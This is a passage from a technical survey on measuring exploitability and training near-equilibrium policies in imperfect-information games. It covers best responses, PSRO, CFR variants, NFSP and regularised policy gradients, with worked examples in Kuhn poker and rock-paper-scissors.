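Papers also differ in which policy they score, and one run can have a different, correct score for each policy. In the matching-pennies run described earlier, the last iterate after thirteen updates was p = 0.91, q = 0.61, and the average policy was p = 0.51, q = 0.55. A best response in that game earns |2p − 1| against player 1 and |2q − 1| against player 2, so the last iterate has an exploitability of (0.82 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.52 and the average policy has an exploitability of (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06.

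Using neural networks creates more candidate policies to score. Savcı's deep-learning version of his method keeps a second network whose weights are a running average of the first one's, so either could be scored. PSRO, a baseline in Yu and colleagues' experiments, ends with a probability mixture over many trained policies, and they train an extra network to imitate the mixture. A poor imitation can be more exploitable than the mixture, which counts against PSRO only if the user needs a single network. Researchers should therefore report which policy they scored for each method, and ideally score the one that somebody would actually use.

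### The exact algorithm

Finding a best response is a one-player problem because, once player 2's policy is fixed, player 2's moves are chance events, like the deal. It is harder than ordinary planning because player 1 must choose the same action in all game states that share an information state.

The standard algorithm first makes a forward pass to calculate each state's *reach weight*, the probability that the deal and player 2's choices lead there, assuming that player 1 always takes the actions on the way. Then it works backwards from player 1's last decisions. At each information state, for each action, it multiplies the payoff that follows in every possible state by that state's reach weight and adds up the results. The action with the highest total is the best response there, and the algorithm uses that total to evaluate player 1's previous decision.

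Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker bets after a pass with every king and half the jacks. Player 1 has passed with the queen and now faces a bet. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6, so the reach weight is 1/12 for the state where player 2 holds the jack and 1/6 for the state where player 2 holds the king. The weighted payoffs total 2/12 − 2/6 = −1/6 for calling and −1/12 − 1/6 = −1/4 for folding, so the best response calls. Dividing both totals by the combined weight of 1/4 gives chips per hand (−2/3 and −1) but doesn't change the choice.

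An easy mistake is to pick the best action in each state instead of in each information state, which lets the best response see the opponent's card. In the random-play example, a best response in the second seat that holds the queen and faces a bet would then call against the jack and fold against the king, for an average payoff of +1/2 instead of 0. This raises the second-seat value from 5/12 to 1/2 and the exploitability from 0.458 to 0.5. Testing on random play in Kuhn poker therefore reveals this mistake as well as a missing factor of 1/2.

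This algorithm visits every state, which is a problem in large games. The 3×3 board games, for example, have over a thousand states for every information state. Large games need a more compact representation called the *sequence form*, which describes a policy by a list with one number for each sequence of the player's own actions. Each number is the product of that player's probabilities along the sequence. For a player 1 who holds the queen and acts uniformly at random, the entries are 1/2 for betting, 1/2 for passing, 1/4 for passing and then calling, and 1/4 for passing and then folding. In Kuhn poker each player's list has 13 entries, two for each of the six information states and one for the start of the game.

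Call the two lists x and y. Player 1's expected return is then

J = xᵀ A y,

where the matrix A has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. An entry is the payoff of the ending that the two sequences lead to, multiplied by the probability of the deal. Kuhn poker has 30 endings (six deals with five ways to end each), so A has 30 entries that count and zeros elsewhere.

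This form helps because the product Ay reduces player 2's strategy to one number for each of player 1's sequences. Against a random player 2, the numbers for player 1's queen are 1/6 for betting, 0 for passing when player 2 also passes, 0 for passing and then calling, and −1/6 for passing and then folding. Working backwards, player 1 does better by calling than by folding, so passing is worth 0 + 0 = 0, which is less than the 1/6 for betting. Dividing 1/6 by the 1/3 chance of holding the queen gives the 1/2 in the first table above.

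### exp-a-spiel and OpenSpiel

Exp-a-spiel is the fast scoring program for the five large games. Rudolph and colleagues estimate that the sequence form is about a thousand times more compact than the full game tree. The matrix A would still be too large to store, so the program generates each entry when needed and then discards it.

A scoring run has three stages. The program first converts the two policies into the lists x and y, which takes time and memory proportional to the number of information states. It then calculates Ay and −Aᵀx, which takes nearly all the computation. On the 3×3 boards, it splits this calculation between processor threads after each player's first move, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 openings to share out. In Liar's Dice, all claims are public and the dice are rolled independently before any claim, so the program instead works out the payoffs for all hands together at each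 public history. Finally, it runs the backward pass, which is quick.

Rudolph and colleagues timed best responses in both programs on a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory:

| Game | Information states | OpenSpiel | exp-a-spiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, one four-sided die each | 1,024 | 1 s | 0.03 s |
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 24,576 | 5 s | 0.04 s |
| Liar's Dice, two three-sided dice each | 24,576 | 10 s | 0.04 s |
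| Liar's Dice, two four-sided dice each | 655,360 | 527 s | 0.45 s |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | out of memory | 11 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, classical | 6.0 million | out of memory | 27 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, abrupt | 23.3 million | out of memory | 27 s |
| Dark Hex 3×3, classical | 6.1 million | out of memory | 47 s |
| Dark Hex 3×3, abrupt | 27.3 million | out of memory | 47 s |

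OpenSpiel computes exploitability fast enough for Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and one-die Liar's Dice. For Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice, it takes almost nine minutes, while exp-a-spiel is more than a thousand times faster.

At 47 seconds per policy, scoring the final policies of 150 training runs on abrupt Dark Hex takes about two hours, and scoring each run at 50 points during training takes about four days. The network also has to produce its action probabilities for every information state before the program can start. Yu and colleagues do this by listing all the information states and saving the probabilities in a table.

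exp-a-spiel also comes with several tabular solvers, and their output is useful for testing a scoring setup. After 512 iterations, the best of them reached an exploitability of 0.0006 on abrupt Dark Hex and 0.0004 on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. If a researcher passes such a policy through the code that normally handles the network and the score is far from zero, then the fault is probably in the conversion, for example in the order of the actions.

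### Trained exploiters for larger games

No program can list every information state of five-dice Liar's Dice. For a game this large, the easiest number to compute is the average return when the two trained policies play each other, but it is a very poor measure of their quality. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play, among other solvers, on abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. After 512 iterations, its policies returned 0.543 to player 1, very close to the game's true value of 0.550, but their exploitability was 0.287.

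The usual substitute is a *trained exploiter*. The researcher freezes the policy and trains a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, then reports how much the new agent wins. Yu and colleagues do this for Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em, training a PPO agent from scratch for 10,000 updates against each policy, with the same network design as that policy.

Yu and colleagues point out that the result is a lower bound on exploitability. The formula takes a maximum over all opposing policies, and the exploiter is only one of them, so a poor exploiter makes a policy look less exploitable than it is. This is some cause for concern, because the exploiter received 10,000 updates, 4% of the 250,000 that the policies received.

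Savcı's results show how loose the bound can be. He trained exploiters against policies for the board game Connect Four, and they won only 43% and 44% of games against the two strongest methods. An exploiter that copied the policy would break even if each side moved first in half the games. A best response must do at least that well, so these exploiters were clearly not best responses. In the Coin Game, where two players compete for coins on a grid, the exploiters lost to the best policies by about 11 points. Savcı concedes that his measure can reward a passive policy in games like this. These scores measure how hard a policy is for a PPO agent with a particular training budget to beat, which is useful to know but is not the same as exploitability.

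The bound can also fail to separate methods when all of them are highly exploitable. On an 11×11 Hex board, Savcı's exploiters won between 89% and 96% of games against every method.

Running an exploiter, with the same budget, on games that also have exact scores would show how good it is. Against random play in Kuhn poker, it should win about 1/2 chip per hand from the first seat and 5/12 from the second. That is a minimal test, and abrupt Dark Hex is a much better one because it is closer in size to the games where the exploiter is needed. Yu and colleagues have exact scores for abrupt Dark Hex and abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, but they report exploiter results only for the three games without exact scores, so the gap between the exploiters' results and the exact scores is unknown.

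The test should include policies from every method in the comparison, because the exploiter may find a larger share of the exploitability for some methods than for others. For instance, policies that play very randomly may give it a weaker signal to learn from. Unequal shares can change the ranking. Suppose one method's policy has an exploitability of 0.10 and the exploiter finds 90% of it, while another's has 0.16 and the exploiter finds half. The measured scores are 0.09 and 0.08, so the more exploitable policy is ranked as the better one.

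In the large game itself, a researcher can plot the exploiter's winnings against its training time. If the winnings are still rising when training ends, the lower bound on exploitability is loose. Training several exploiters and keeping the strongest tightens the bound, as long as its final score comes from new games, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate the true value.

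Two groups that train similar exploiters can underestimate exploitability by similar amounts, so agreement between their results doesn't show that either is accurate. For example, Rudolph and colleagues trained exploiters against magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a regularised method, and measured exploitability of about 0.14 on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 on abrupt Dark Hex. The original MMD paper had reported 0.15 and 0.20. Rudolph and colleagues ran this comparison to check their implementation of MMD, and the close match is good evidence that it was correct.

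### Head-to-head play

The other common substitute is to let the trained policies play each other. However, results in these games can be *intransitive*, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

In rock-paper-scissors, policy A is close to equilibrium and plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Policy B always plays paper, and policy C always plays scissors. The table lists the average points per game that each row's policy scores against each column's policy.

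| | against A | against B | against C | Average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B: always paper | +0.1 | | −1 | −0.45 | 1 |
| C: always scissors | −0.1 | +1 | | +0.45 | 1 |

B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. In a league of the three, C comes first by a wide margin because it wins every game against B, even though anyone who plays rock wins every game against C. Without B, A would come first. A ranking by head-to-head play therefore depends on which policies the researcher includes. As Rudolph and colleagues note, papers don't share a common set of opponents, so readers can't compare results across papers.

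Head-to-head results also suffer from sampling noise. When every game ends in a win or a loss of one point, an average over 1,024 games has a standard error of about 0.03. In Liar's Dice, Yu and colleagues' method beat MMD by 0.008 over five sets of 1,024 games, with a spread of 0.035, and they mark the difference as unreliable. exp-a-spiel can calculate head-to-head results exactly for its five games, which removes the noise, but the results can still be intransitive.

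An equilibrium policy doesn't work well as a common opponent either, because an exploitable player can break even against it. *AlphaExploitem* includes a Kuhn poker player called the "maniac", who bets every jack as a bluff. An equilibrium player calls with the queen just often enough that betting the jack earns the same as passing, so the maniac loses nothing by bluffing too much. It breaks even against equilibrium when the seats are shared equally, as another equilibrium player would, but a best response earns 0.25 chips per hand from it.

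Yu and colleagues find that head-to-head results and trained exploiters rank the methods in broadly the same order, and they take this as some evidence that the exploiters are informative. But nearly all the agents, including the exploiters, learned with PPO and may well overlook the same weaknesses. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were likely to fail in different ways.

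### What exploitability leaves out

As in rock-paper-scissors, a policy with zero exploitability may still win very little from a weak opponent. *AlphaExploitem* calculates what an equilibrium player and a best response earn against several weak Kuhn poker players, in chips per hand averaged over both seats:

| Weak player | Equilibrium player earns | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
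| Calls too much, bets only with the king | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Bets or calls at every turn | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| The maniac | 0 | 0.250 |
| Bets and calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 |

Against the seven weak players in *AlphaExploitem*'s training set, the equilibrium player averages 0.079 and the best response 0.406. A method that learns to adapt to weak opponents might therefore earn several times as much as an equilibrium policy and still have a worse exploitability score. Comparing earnings against weak players requires a separate measurement.

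Exploitability also doesn't distinguish between equilibria, since it is zero for all of them, though they may perform differently against weak players. In the first seat in Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player bets the jack with probability *b* and the king with probability 3*b*. Against a player who never bets or calls, betting the jack wins a chip and passing it loses one, the queen breaks even on average, and the king always wins a chip. The average winnings are (2*b* − 1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 2*b*/3, which rises from 0 at *b* = 0 to 2/9 of a chip at *b* = 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* gives *b* = 1/3 for its equilibrium but reports 0.067 for this seat, which matches *b* = 0.1.

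Finally, exploitability does not depend on how often a flaw comes up in play. Suppose player 1 follows the Kuhn equilibrium with *b* = 0, which means never opening with a bet. Player 2 plays the equilibrium after a pass but would fold every card, even the king, to an opening bet. When they play each other, both make only equilibrium moves, and player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. But an opponent who opens with a bet wins a chip from player 2 every time. The best response to player 2 bets with the jack and the queen. With the king it passes and calls any bet, which earns slightly more, 7/6 of a chip on average, because player 2 sometimes bluffs with the jack. The best response therefore averages (1 + 1 + 7/6) / 3 = 19/18 in the first seat, so the exploitability is (19/18 + 1/18) / 2 = 0.556, worse than random play.

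Self-play can easily produce this kind of flaw, because a network gets no practice in situations that its opponent never creates. Whether the flaw matters depends on the opponents the policy will face. An adversary looking for weaknesses would find it with its first opening bet, but a passive opponent might never come across it. A researcher can tell a hidden flaw like this from one that shows up in ordinary play by checking how often self-play contains the moves that the best response relies on, such as the opening bet, which never occurs in self-play in this example.

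## Training with best responses or with regret

In plain self-play, policies cycle because each player responds only to the opponent's latest policy. Two older families of methods respond to the whole history of play. One repeatedly computes best responses to the opponent's past policies, and the other keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better it would have done than the policy played. Both began as tabular solvers with convergence proofs, and researchers later replaced the tables with neural networks.

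### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player finds a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played, adds it to their own average, and repeats. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with rock:

| Round | Both play | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | What each sign earns against that average |
|---|---|---|---|
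| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, **1**, −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −1/2, **1/2**, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −2/3, 1/3, **1/3** |
| 4 | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −1/4, 0, **1/4** |
| 5 | Scissors | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0, −1/5, **1/5** |

The bold entry marks the best response, which both players play in the next round. Its value is the exploitability of the average policy, which falls from 1 to 1/5. The policy played in any single round is deterministic, so its exploitability is always 1. Paper and scissors tie after round 3. If the players stayed with paper instead of switching to scissors, the exploitability of the average policy after round 4 would be 1/2 instead of 1/4.

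Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Each round takes one full pass over the game to compute best responses, the same calculation used to measure a policy's exploitability. Fictitious play can need many rounds, however. In tests by Rudolph and colleagues, it still had an exploitability of 0.193 on abrupt Dark Hex after 512 rounds.

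### Neural Fictitious Self-Play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), which uses neural networks for both parts of fictitious play. Each player has a best-response network, which estimates each action's expected return and nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate, and an average-policy network, which learns to imitate the player's own past best responses.

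The best-response network has to beat the opponent's current average strategy, so it learns from a circular buffer that holds only recent moves (200,000 on Leduc poker). The average-strategy network has to give every past best response equal weight, so it learns from a *reservoir*, a fixed-size random sample of all the moves the best response has made. Once the reservoir is full, the n-th move enters with probability capacity/n and replaces a random stored move. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent moves, training on Leduc poker diverged.

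The players must also choose which of their two policies to play against each other. If they always used the average, the best-response network could still learn, but there would be no best-response moves for the average network to imitate. If they always used the best response, neither would face the other's average. Heinrich and Silver therefore have each player choose before each game, using the best response with probability η, the *anticipatory parameter*, and the average otherwise. Only the best-response games go into the reservoir. They set η to 0.1. At 0.5 the exploitability stopped improving early. At 1 the method becomes ordinary self-play with a network that records the average, and that average did not approach equilibrium either.

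Robinson's proof assumes exact best responses and exact averages, but NFSP only approximates both. Its best-response network is never fully trained, and the average policy it trains against keeps changing. Heinrich and Silver tested the effect of such errors in the tabular algorithm. More noise in the best responses gave worse results, though the results still improved with more rounds. Updating the average with a constant step, which overweights recent policies, made the results plateau.

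### Double oracle and PSRO

Double oracle, published in 2003, also collects best responses but finds the mixture by solving a smaller game. Each player keeps a short list of policies. The players solve the game restricted to those lists, then add a best response to the solution. In rock-paper-scissors, if the lists contain only rock, the players add paper. The solution of the rock-and-paper game is always to play paper, so they add scissors next. With all three signs on the lists, the solution is the equilibrium of the full game.

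The exploitability along the way is 1, 1 and then 0. Fictitious play gradually approaches an equilibrium without quite reaching it, while double oracle's exploitability can stay high until it adds the last missing policy. Double oracle stops when a best response gains nothing, which means the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. In the worst case it has to add every deterministic policy first, and Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

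Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned double oracle into policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A round of PSRO goes as follows:

1. Draw opponents from the current mixture over the population, and train a new policy (an *oracle*) against them with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Add each player's new oracle to that player's population.
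3. Play the new policies against the old ones and enter the average results in a payoff table.
4. Compute a new mixture from the table.

Step 4 can weight the opponents in many ways. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and the equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues worried that responding only to an equilibrium mixture leaves policies untested in situations the mixture never reaches, so they gave every policy in the population some minimum weight. In a parallel version of their method, the largest minimum they describe (40% of the weight spread evenly) gave the lowest NashConv on Leduc poker.

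Going from K to K + 1 policies per player adds 2K + 1 entries to the table. With 1,000 games per entry, the OpenSpiel setting that Rudolph and colleagues started from, a population of 20 needs 400,000 games to fill the table. A comparison should count those games in PSRO's budget. Sampling noise in the entries also affects the mixture.

The guarantee depends even more on the oracles. In double oracle, a best response that gains nothing proves that the players have reached equilibrium, but in PSRO it may only mean that the oracle trained badly. Training each oracle longer may help, but it leaves fewer rounds under a fixed budget. When Rudolph and colleagues raised the range of games per oracle from 125–8,000 to 2,500–160,000, the results got worse. On abrupt Dark Hex, the best tenth of settings had exploitability of at most 0.75 in the lower range and at most 0.93 in the higher one. More than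 half of the settings in each range were maximally exploitable.

PSRO's final policy is a mixture of policies, from which a player draws one per game. On Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than NFSP's at first but levelled off at a higher value. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that NFSP is better at mixing actions late in a hand, because PSRO only mixes whole policies. PSRO earned more against weak fixed opponents, which exploitability doesn't measure.

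Among recent PSRO variants, *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the game simulation, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the number of samples needed to train best responses. A comparison that includes only the 2017 version of PSRO therefore does not evaluate the family as a whole.

### Regret matching and CFR

Regret-based methods never compute a best response. The *regret* of an action is how much more it would have earned than the player's policy did. *Regret matching* adds up each action's regret over all rounds and plays actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring those with negative totals. If no total is positive, it plays uniformly at random.

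Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs regret matching separately at every information state. With v(I, a) for the value of action a at information state I, and v(I) for the value of the current policy there, the update is

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I), R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + r(I, a),

next policy(I, a) = max(R(I, a), 0) / sum over actions b of max(R(I, b), 0).

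The values are "counterfactual" because they carry the reach weights of the best-response algorithm, which assume that the player always heads for that state.

In iteration 1 of training on Kuhn poker, both players act at random. When player 1 opens with the queen, betting is worth 1/6, as in the earlier example, and passing is worth −1/12, because player 1 sometimes folds to a bet. The random policy is worth the average of the two, 1/24, so the regrets are 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing, and player 1 will always open by betting the queen in iteration 2.

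After iteration 1, player 2 folds the jack to a bet, calls with the queen or king, and always bets after a pass. If player 1 bets the queen, it now wins one chip from the jack and loses two to the king, which is worth −1/6 after weighting. Passing is worth 0, because player 1 has learned to call with the queen and wins as often as it loses.

| Player 1 opening with the queen | Bet | Pass |
|---|---|---|
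| Regret in iteration 1 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| Regret in iteration 2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total | 1/8 | 1/24 |
| Policy in iteration 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

At equilibrium player 1 never opens with the queen, so the policy is now moving in the right direction.

CFR guarantees that each player's average regret after T iterations is at most N · Δ · √A / √T, where N is the player's number of information states, Δ the range of the payoffs and A the largest number of actions. If both average regrets are at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average policies. As in fictitious play, the policy that converges is the average, with each past policy weighted at each state by how often it would have reached that state.

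In large games the bound is almost uninformative. For abrupt Dark Hex, it is in the millions after 512 iterations, although no player can win more than 1. In practice, CFR does far better than the bound guarantees. Rudolph and colleagues ran each of the following solvers for 512 iterations. Discounted CFR is a variant of CFR that gives less weight to early iterations.

| Exploitability after 512 iterations | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
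|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

### Deep CFR

CFR visits every state of the game and stores the total regret for every action. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) samples parts of the game instead and uses a neural network in place of the stored totals. For one player at a time, it plays through the game a fixed number of times, trying every action at that player's decisions and sampling one action for the opponent and one outcome for each deal. It stores the resulting regrets in a reservoir, trains a network from scratch to predict the average regret of each action, and applies regret matching to the network's output to get the next policy.

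Brown and colleagues proved a version of CFR's guarantee with an extra term that depends on the network's training error and doesn't shrink with more iterations. Their experiments on a simplified Texas hold'em with two betting rounds fit this well. Using fewer playthroughs per iteration slowed learning but led to the same final exploitability. Using fewer network updates per iteration didn't change the speed, but exploitability levelled off at a higher value. When tuning, more playthroughs should therefore help if exploitability falls slowly, while more updates or a larger network should help if it levels off too early.

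Two small choices each left exploitability about 50% higher. One was continuing to train the old network instead of training a new one from scratch. The other was playing uniformly when no regret is positive, as ordinary regret matching does, instead of picking the action with the highest regret.

Deep CFR uses few game samples but a lot of computation. In those experiments, each iteration used 10,000 playthroughs and then 4,000 network updates on batches of 10,000 samples. Deep CFR therefore compares better with other methods when results are plotted against game steps than against hours.

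At the end, Deep CFR trains another network to imitate the average policy, which adds another error. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) avoids this error by dropping that network. Its method, SD-CFR, saves the regret network from every iteration and draws one at random to play each game, which is the exact averaging method described earlier. This takes more disk space, because the user has to store hundreds of networks rather than one.

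### Learning from single hands: DREAM and ESCHER

Deep CFR tries every action, so it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier point in the game. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program gets a result only for the action it takes, but it can still estimate regrets by *importance sampling*, which divides each result by the probability of having sampled it.

Suppose an action is worth exactly 1 chip and the program tries it 5% of the time. It records 1/0.05 = 20 when it tries the action and 0 otherwise. The average is correct, but the standard deviation is 4.4. If reaching the result takes three such choices in a row, the program records 8,000 on average once in 8,000 hands and 0 otherwise, and the standard deviation is 89. A table can average out this noise over enough visits, but a network has to fit a few very large targets among thousands of zeros, and the targets change at the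 next iteration.

*DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) reduces the noise with a *baseline*, a second network that predicts what each action will earn. During training, the baseline takes both players' cards as input. The program divides only the difference between the result and the baseline's prediction by the probability of trying the action. If the baseline predicts 0.9 in the example with one choice, the program records 0.9 + 0.1/0.05 = 2.9 when it tries the action and 0.9 otherwise. The average is still 1, and the standard deviation is ten times smaller.

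With this correction, DREAM matched SD-CFR on Leduc poker without needing a simulator, while the same method without a baseline did poorly. But DREAM still uses the division, and its regret bound contains the factor (A/ε)ᵈ, where A is the number of actions, ε is the share of random exploration and d is the number of decisions a player makes. If ε is 0.5, the factor is 1,296 for Leduc poker, with three actions and up to four decisions, and about 1.9 million for a board game with nine actions and five decisions. Good results on Leduc are therefore weak evidence of how well DREAM will do in longer games.

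*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removes the division. It uses the second network's prediction directly as the value of each action, and the player whose regrets are being updated follows a fixed policy, usually uniform. This policy visits some information states more often than others, which scales the regrets at each state by a factor that stays the same throughout training. The factor is the same for every action at a state, so it cancels out in regret matching.

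In the example, ESCHER would record 0.9 every time, so its estimate has no noise but may be off by 0.1, and more samples would not remove that error. The convergence proof assumes a perfect value network. McAleer and colleagues measured variance orders of magnitude lower than DREAM's, and their agent beat DREAM and NFSP in over 90% of games of dark chess. Choosing moves uniformly also means that the network sees little of the positions that good players reach. On an empty board with nine cells, for example, a uniform player makes any particular sequence of three moves in only one game out of 504. Rudolph and colleagues regard this as ESCHER's main weakness, and in their experiments none of NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER beat well-tuned policy-gradient methods.

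### What to tune and which policy to score

These methods have many settings that interact. Rudolph and colleagues tuned 13 for NFSP, 8 for PSRO and 9 for ESCHER. The settings below are the most likely to decide the result.

| Method | Policy to score | Settings to include in a sweep |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Average-policy network | Both learning rates, η, exploration schedule, memory sizes |
| PSRO | Mixture over the population | Games per oracle, games per table entry, choice of mixture, the oracle's learning rate |
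| Deep CFR | Average-policy network, or saved regret networks | Playthroughs and network updates per iteration, memory size, network size |
| DREAM | Saved regret networks | The same, plus exploration share and baseline updates |
| ESCHER | Average-policy network | Playthroughs, updates and batch sizes for the value and regret networks |

Some hyperparameters matter only at certain run lengths. In an NFSP run of 10 million moves, each player makes about 5 million, and with η at 0.1 only about 500,000 of them go into the reservoir. A reservoir with room for two million never fills, so trying larger ones wastes part of the search.

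*PT-DCFR* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tunes settings during training. It trains a population of Deep CFR agents in parallel, and the agents share samples. At regular intervals it ranks the agents by exploitability and replaces the networks and settings of the worst with those of the best, making small random changes to the settings. The refined version, P2T-DCFR, also ranks settings by how much their agents have been improving, so that a promising setting isn't lost because its agent started badly.

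| Exploitability | Deep CFR | SD-CFR | P2T-DCFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.178 ± 0.045 | 0.112 ± 0.015 | 0.098 ± 0.021 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.095 ± 0.006 | 0.073 ± 0.004 | 0.063 ± 0.012 |

P2T-DCFR clearly beats plain Deep CFR, but its lead over SD-CFR is within the spread of the results. How much the tuning contributed is also unclear. In a separate test on Leduc poker, sharing samples without tuning cut Deep CFR's exploitability from 0.100 to 0.060, which is lower than any result in the table. Cai and colleagues don't explain why Deep CFR scored 0.100 there and 0.178 in the main comparison. P2T-DCFR also uses the exact exploitability during training, which the other methods don't use and which isn't available in a very large game.

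### The tabular reference line

Deep methods on small games should be compared with a good tabular solver, and those solvers have improved a lot. At iteration t, before adding the new regrets, Discounted CFR multiplies positive regret totals by tᵅ/(tᵅ + 1), negative ones by tᵝ/(tᵝ + 1), and the running average policy by (t/(t + 1))ᵞ. With the usual settings of α = 1.5, β = 0 and γ = 2, about half the weight in the average policy comes from the last fifth of the run.

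Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2026), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, argue that this still gives too much weight to the poor early policies. They change the settings during a run of n iterations:

α = 1 + 3t/n, β = −1 − 2t/n, γ = 30 − 5t/n.

Now about half the weight comes from the last 3% of the run. The paper also applies the γ schedule to predictive CFR⁺, a variant that uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. Over ten games and 1,000 iterations, this second algorithm's exploitability was on average 12.5 orders of magnitude lower than that of the best earlier solver. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice with six-sided dice, the scheduled version of discounted CFR was better by more than a factor of ten, so it is the better reference for those two games. All of this ran on a single laptop processor.

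Leduc poker is easy to solve, so an exploitability of 0.098 on it measures how much a method loses by using networks and samples. The tabular solver doesn't need an unusual amount of data either. On Leduc's 9,457 states, 1,000 full passes make about 9.5 million visits, close to the 10 million steps that Rudolph and colleagues gave each deep method. Abrupt Dark Hex has 29 billion states, so a single pass visits about 2,900 times as many as a deep method sees in its whole run.

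## Training with regularised policy gradients

NFSP, PSRO and the CFR family approach equilibrium through a record of past play, such as an average policy or a running total of regrets. Regularised policy-gradient methods instead change each player's objective by subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy. If the penalty is strong enough for the step size, the players stop cycling and the last iterate itself converges.

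### How a pull towards a reference stops the cycling

In the matching-pennies run described earlier, each gradient step multiplied the players' squared distance from equilibrium by 1.25. Now subtract 0.8(p − 1/2)² from player 1's return and 0.8(q − 1/2)² from player 2's, so that each player pays for moving away from an even mix. With the same learning rate of 0.125, the updates become

p ← p + 0.25 (2q − 1) − 0.2 (p − 1/2), q ← q − 0.25 (2p − 1) − 0.2 (q − 1/2).

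The rotation is still there, but each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. Starting 0.1 away from equilibrium, the players are 0.056 away after ten steps and 0.010 away after forty.

A weaker penalty requires a lower learning rate. If the penalty is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the factor is 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06 and the players still spiral outwards, though more slowly than with no penalty. Halving the learning rate reduces the factor to 0.95² + 0.25² = 0.965, and the players converge.

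The property behind this is *strong monotonicity*. Write z for a pair of policies and G(z) for the two players' gradients stacked in one vector, with signs chosen so that both players move against G. The game is strongly monotone if there is a number μ > 0 such that, for any two pairs z and z′,

(G(z) − G(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ μ ‖z − z′‖².

Two training runs that start from different policies and take very small steps therefore move closer together. In plain matching pennies the left side is exactly zero, so the two runs circle at a constant distance apart. With the 0.8 penalty it equals 1.6 ‖z − z′‖². A strongly monotone game can have only one solution, because a run that starts at a solution stays there, and two such runs would never get closer.

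Most methods measure the distance from the reference policy ρ with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

which is zero only when the policies are the same. If ρ is uniform over n actions, this equals log n minus the entropy of π. Pulling a policy towards uniform is therefore the same thing as giving it an entropy bonus.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, prove a convergence rate for such a method. Let α be the regularisation strength, η the step size, and L a bound on how quickly the payoffs change when the policies change. If η is at most α/L², each update multiplies the bound on the divergence from the solution by 1/(1 + ηα). At the largest allowed step, ηα equals α²/L², so halving α makes the guaranteed convergence about four times slower.

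### The quantal response equilibrium

The solution of the regularised game is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original one. With a uniform reference it is a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined in 1995. In a game with one decision per player, each player's policy satisfies

π(a) ∝ exp( q(a) / α ),

where q(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the other player's policy. Better actions get more probability, but bad ones never drop to zero.

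The mixture of 42% rock, 37% paper and 21% scissors in the earlier game with doubled scissors payoffs is the QRE for α = 0.2. Against it, rock earns 0.040, paper 0.013 and scissors −0.106. Dividing these payoffs by 0.2 and taking exponentials gives 1.22, 1.07 and 0.59, which are in the proportions 42 : 37 : 21. At a Nash equilibrium, all three signs would earn the same payoff.

The formula also limits how much a player in a QRE loses by not playing the best action. The player could switch to that action and give up the entropy bonus, which is worth at most α log n. Since the QRE policy maximises payoff plus bonus, the best action can't earn more than α log n above it. For three actions and α = 0.2, the limit is 0.22 and the actual loss is 0.04.

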